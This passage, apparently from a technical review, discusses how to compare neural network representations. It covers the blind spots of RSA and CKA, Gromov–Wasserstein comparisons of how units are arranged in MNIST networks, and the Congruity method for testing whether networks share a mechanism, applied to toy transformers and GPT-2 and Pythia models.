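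RSA and CKA may miss such a match because they respond to duplicated units. Yamins and Nayebi, drawing on work by Theiss and colleagues, divide a layer's similarity matrix into a core that the task determines and a remainder that comes from redundancy and rescaling. The remainder can dominate the score, so they propose removing it before comparing networks. They also predict that, among networks that perform a hard task well, ridge regression will track behaviour better than RSA or CKA. Bo and colleagues found that RSA and CKA tracked behaviour better than linear prediction did, but their collection included untrained networks, to which the theory does not apply. Nobody has yet tested the prediction on suitable networks.

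### The same readouts from differently organised units

Two networks with matching similarity matrices may also differ in how their individual units respond. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) distinguish decoding, or what can be read from the whole layer, from encoding, or how individual units respond. RSA compares the rows of an activation matrix, one for each input. An encoding comparison uses the columns, placing each unit at a point determined by its responses to all the inputs.

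The researchers trained 40 convolutional networks on MNIST, 20 with the usual objective and 20 with an added objective that made units with the same preferred digit respond more alike. Both groups reached about 98.5 per cent accuracy. Most units in the ordinary networks responded to several digits to varying degrees, while units in the other networks formed separate clusters specialised for particular digits.

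The researchers compared the arrangement of units using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which is based on the pairing of two sets of points that best preserves the distances within each set. The table shows each group's average similarity to ordinary networks.

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with clustered units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Linear CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes fit | 0.950 | 0.941 |
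| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. The networks with clustered units also used more distinct sets of units for different digits, and connections between units that preferred the same digit were more common. The clustered networks were 28.2 per cent accurate on heavily blurred images, compared with 31.8 per cent for the ordinary networks. The extra training objective could have caused this difference in some other way, so the experiment does not prove that the arrangement of units was responsible.

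A low Gromov–Wasserstein similarity does not establish a functional difference either, because the next layer can undo a rotation that rearranges the units. Bertram and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure alongside RSA and CKA. In recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex, they found that a well-chosen 5 per cent of neurons achieved near-maximum scores on most decoding measures. A high score may thus depend on a small part of a layer and provide little information about the rest.

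### Testing whether two networks share a mechanism

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour as a sequence of understandable steps. They often begin by finding a circuit, the part of the network that produces the behaviour. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) asked whether similarity scores could show that two networks follow the same steps before anyone works out what those steps are.

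They call two explanations equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Their method, Congruity, approximates this definition:

1. Create a variant of each network by changing components outside its circuit, so that the explanation of its behaviour should stay the same.
2. Check whether the first network's hidden activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the second network, judging closeness by how well linear maps relate them.
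3. Make the same check starting from the second network.
4. Repeat with new variants and count how often each network is closer to its own variant.

If this happens about half the time, similarity cannot distinguish the other network from a variant, and the score is close to 1. If it always happens, the score is 0. Comparing a network with its own variants shows how much the activations can vary while the mechanism stays the same, a baseline that a CKA score alone lacks.

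Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks whose mechanisms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and two counted its entries. They built each algorithm into a transformer and made 100 versions with different designs and weights, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Scores were high for networks with the same algorithm and low for those with different ones. The four sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another but 0.01 with the counting algorithms, so the method also detected broader similarities between mechanisms.

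They then used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in the Pythia family. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. The families also differ in training data and design, which could make scores higher within a family than between families, whatever the models' mechanisms. The experiment with known algorithms is better evidence because it varied the designs of networks that shared an algorithm.

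The researchers also proved upper and lower limits on how different two mechanisms can be, given the similarity of their representations. The upper limit becomes loose when many dissimilar networks can carry out the same mechanism, or when a linear map poorly describes the relation between their activations. Congruity requires knowing which components can change without affecting the behaviour, but not an explanation of either network. For the language models, knowledge of these components came from circuits other researchers had already found.
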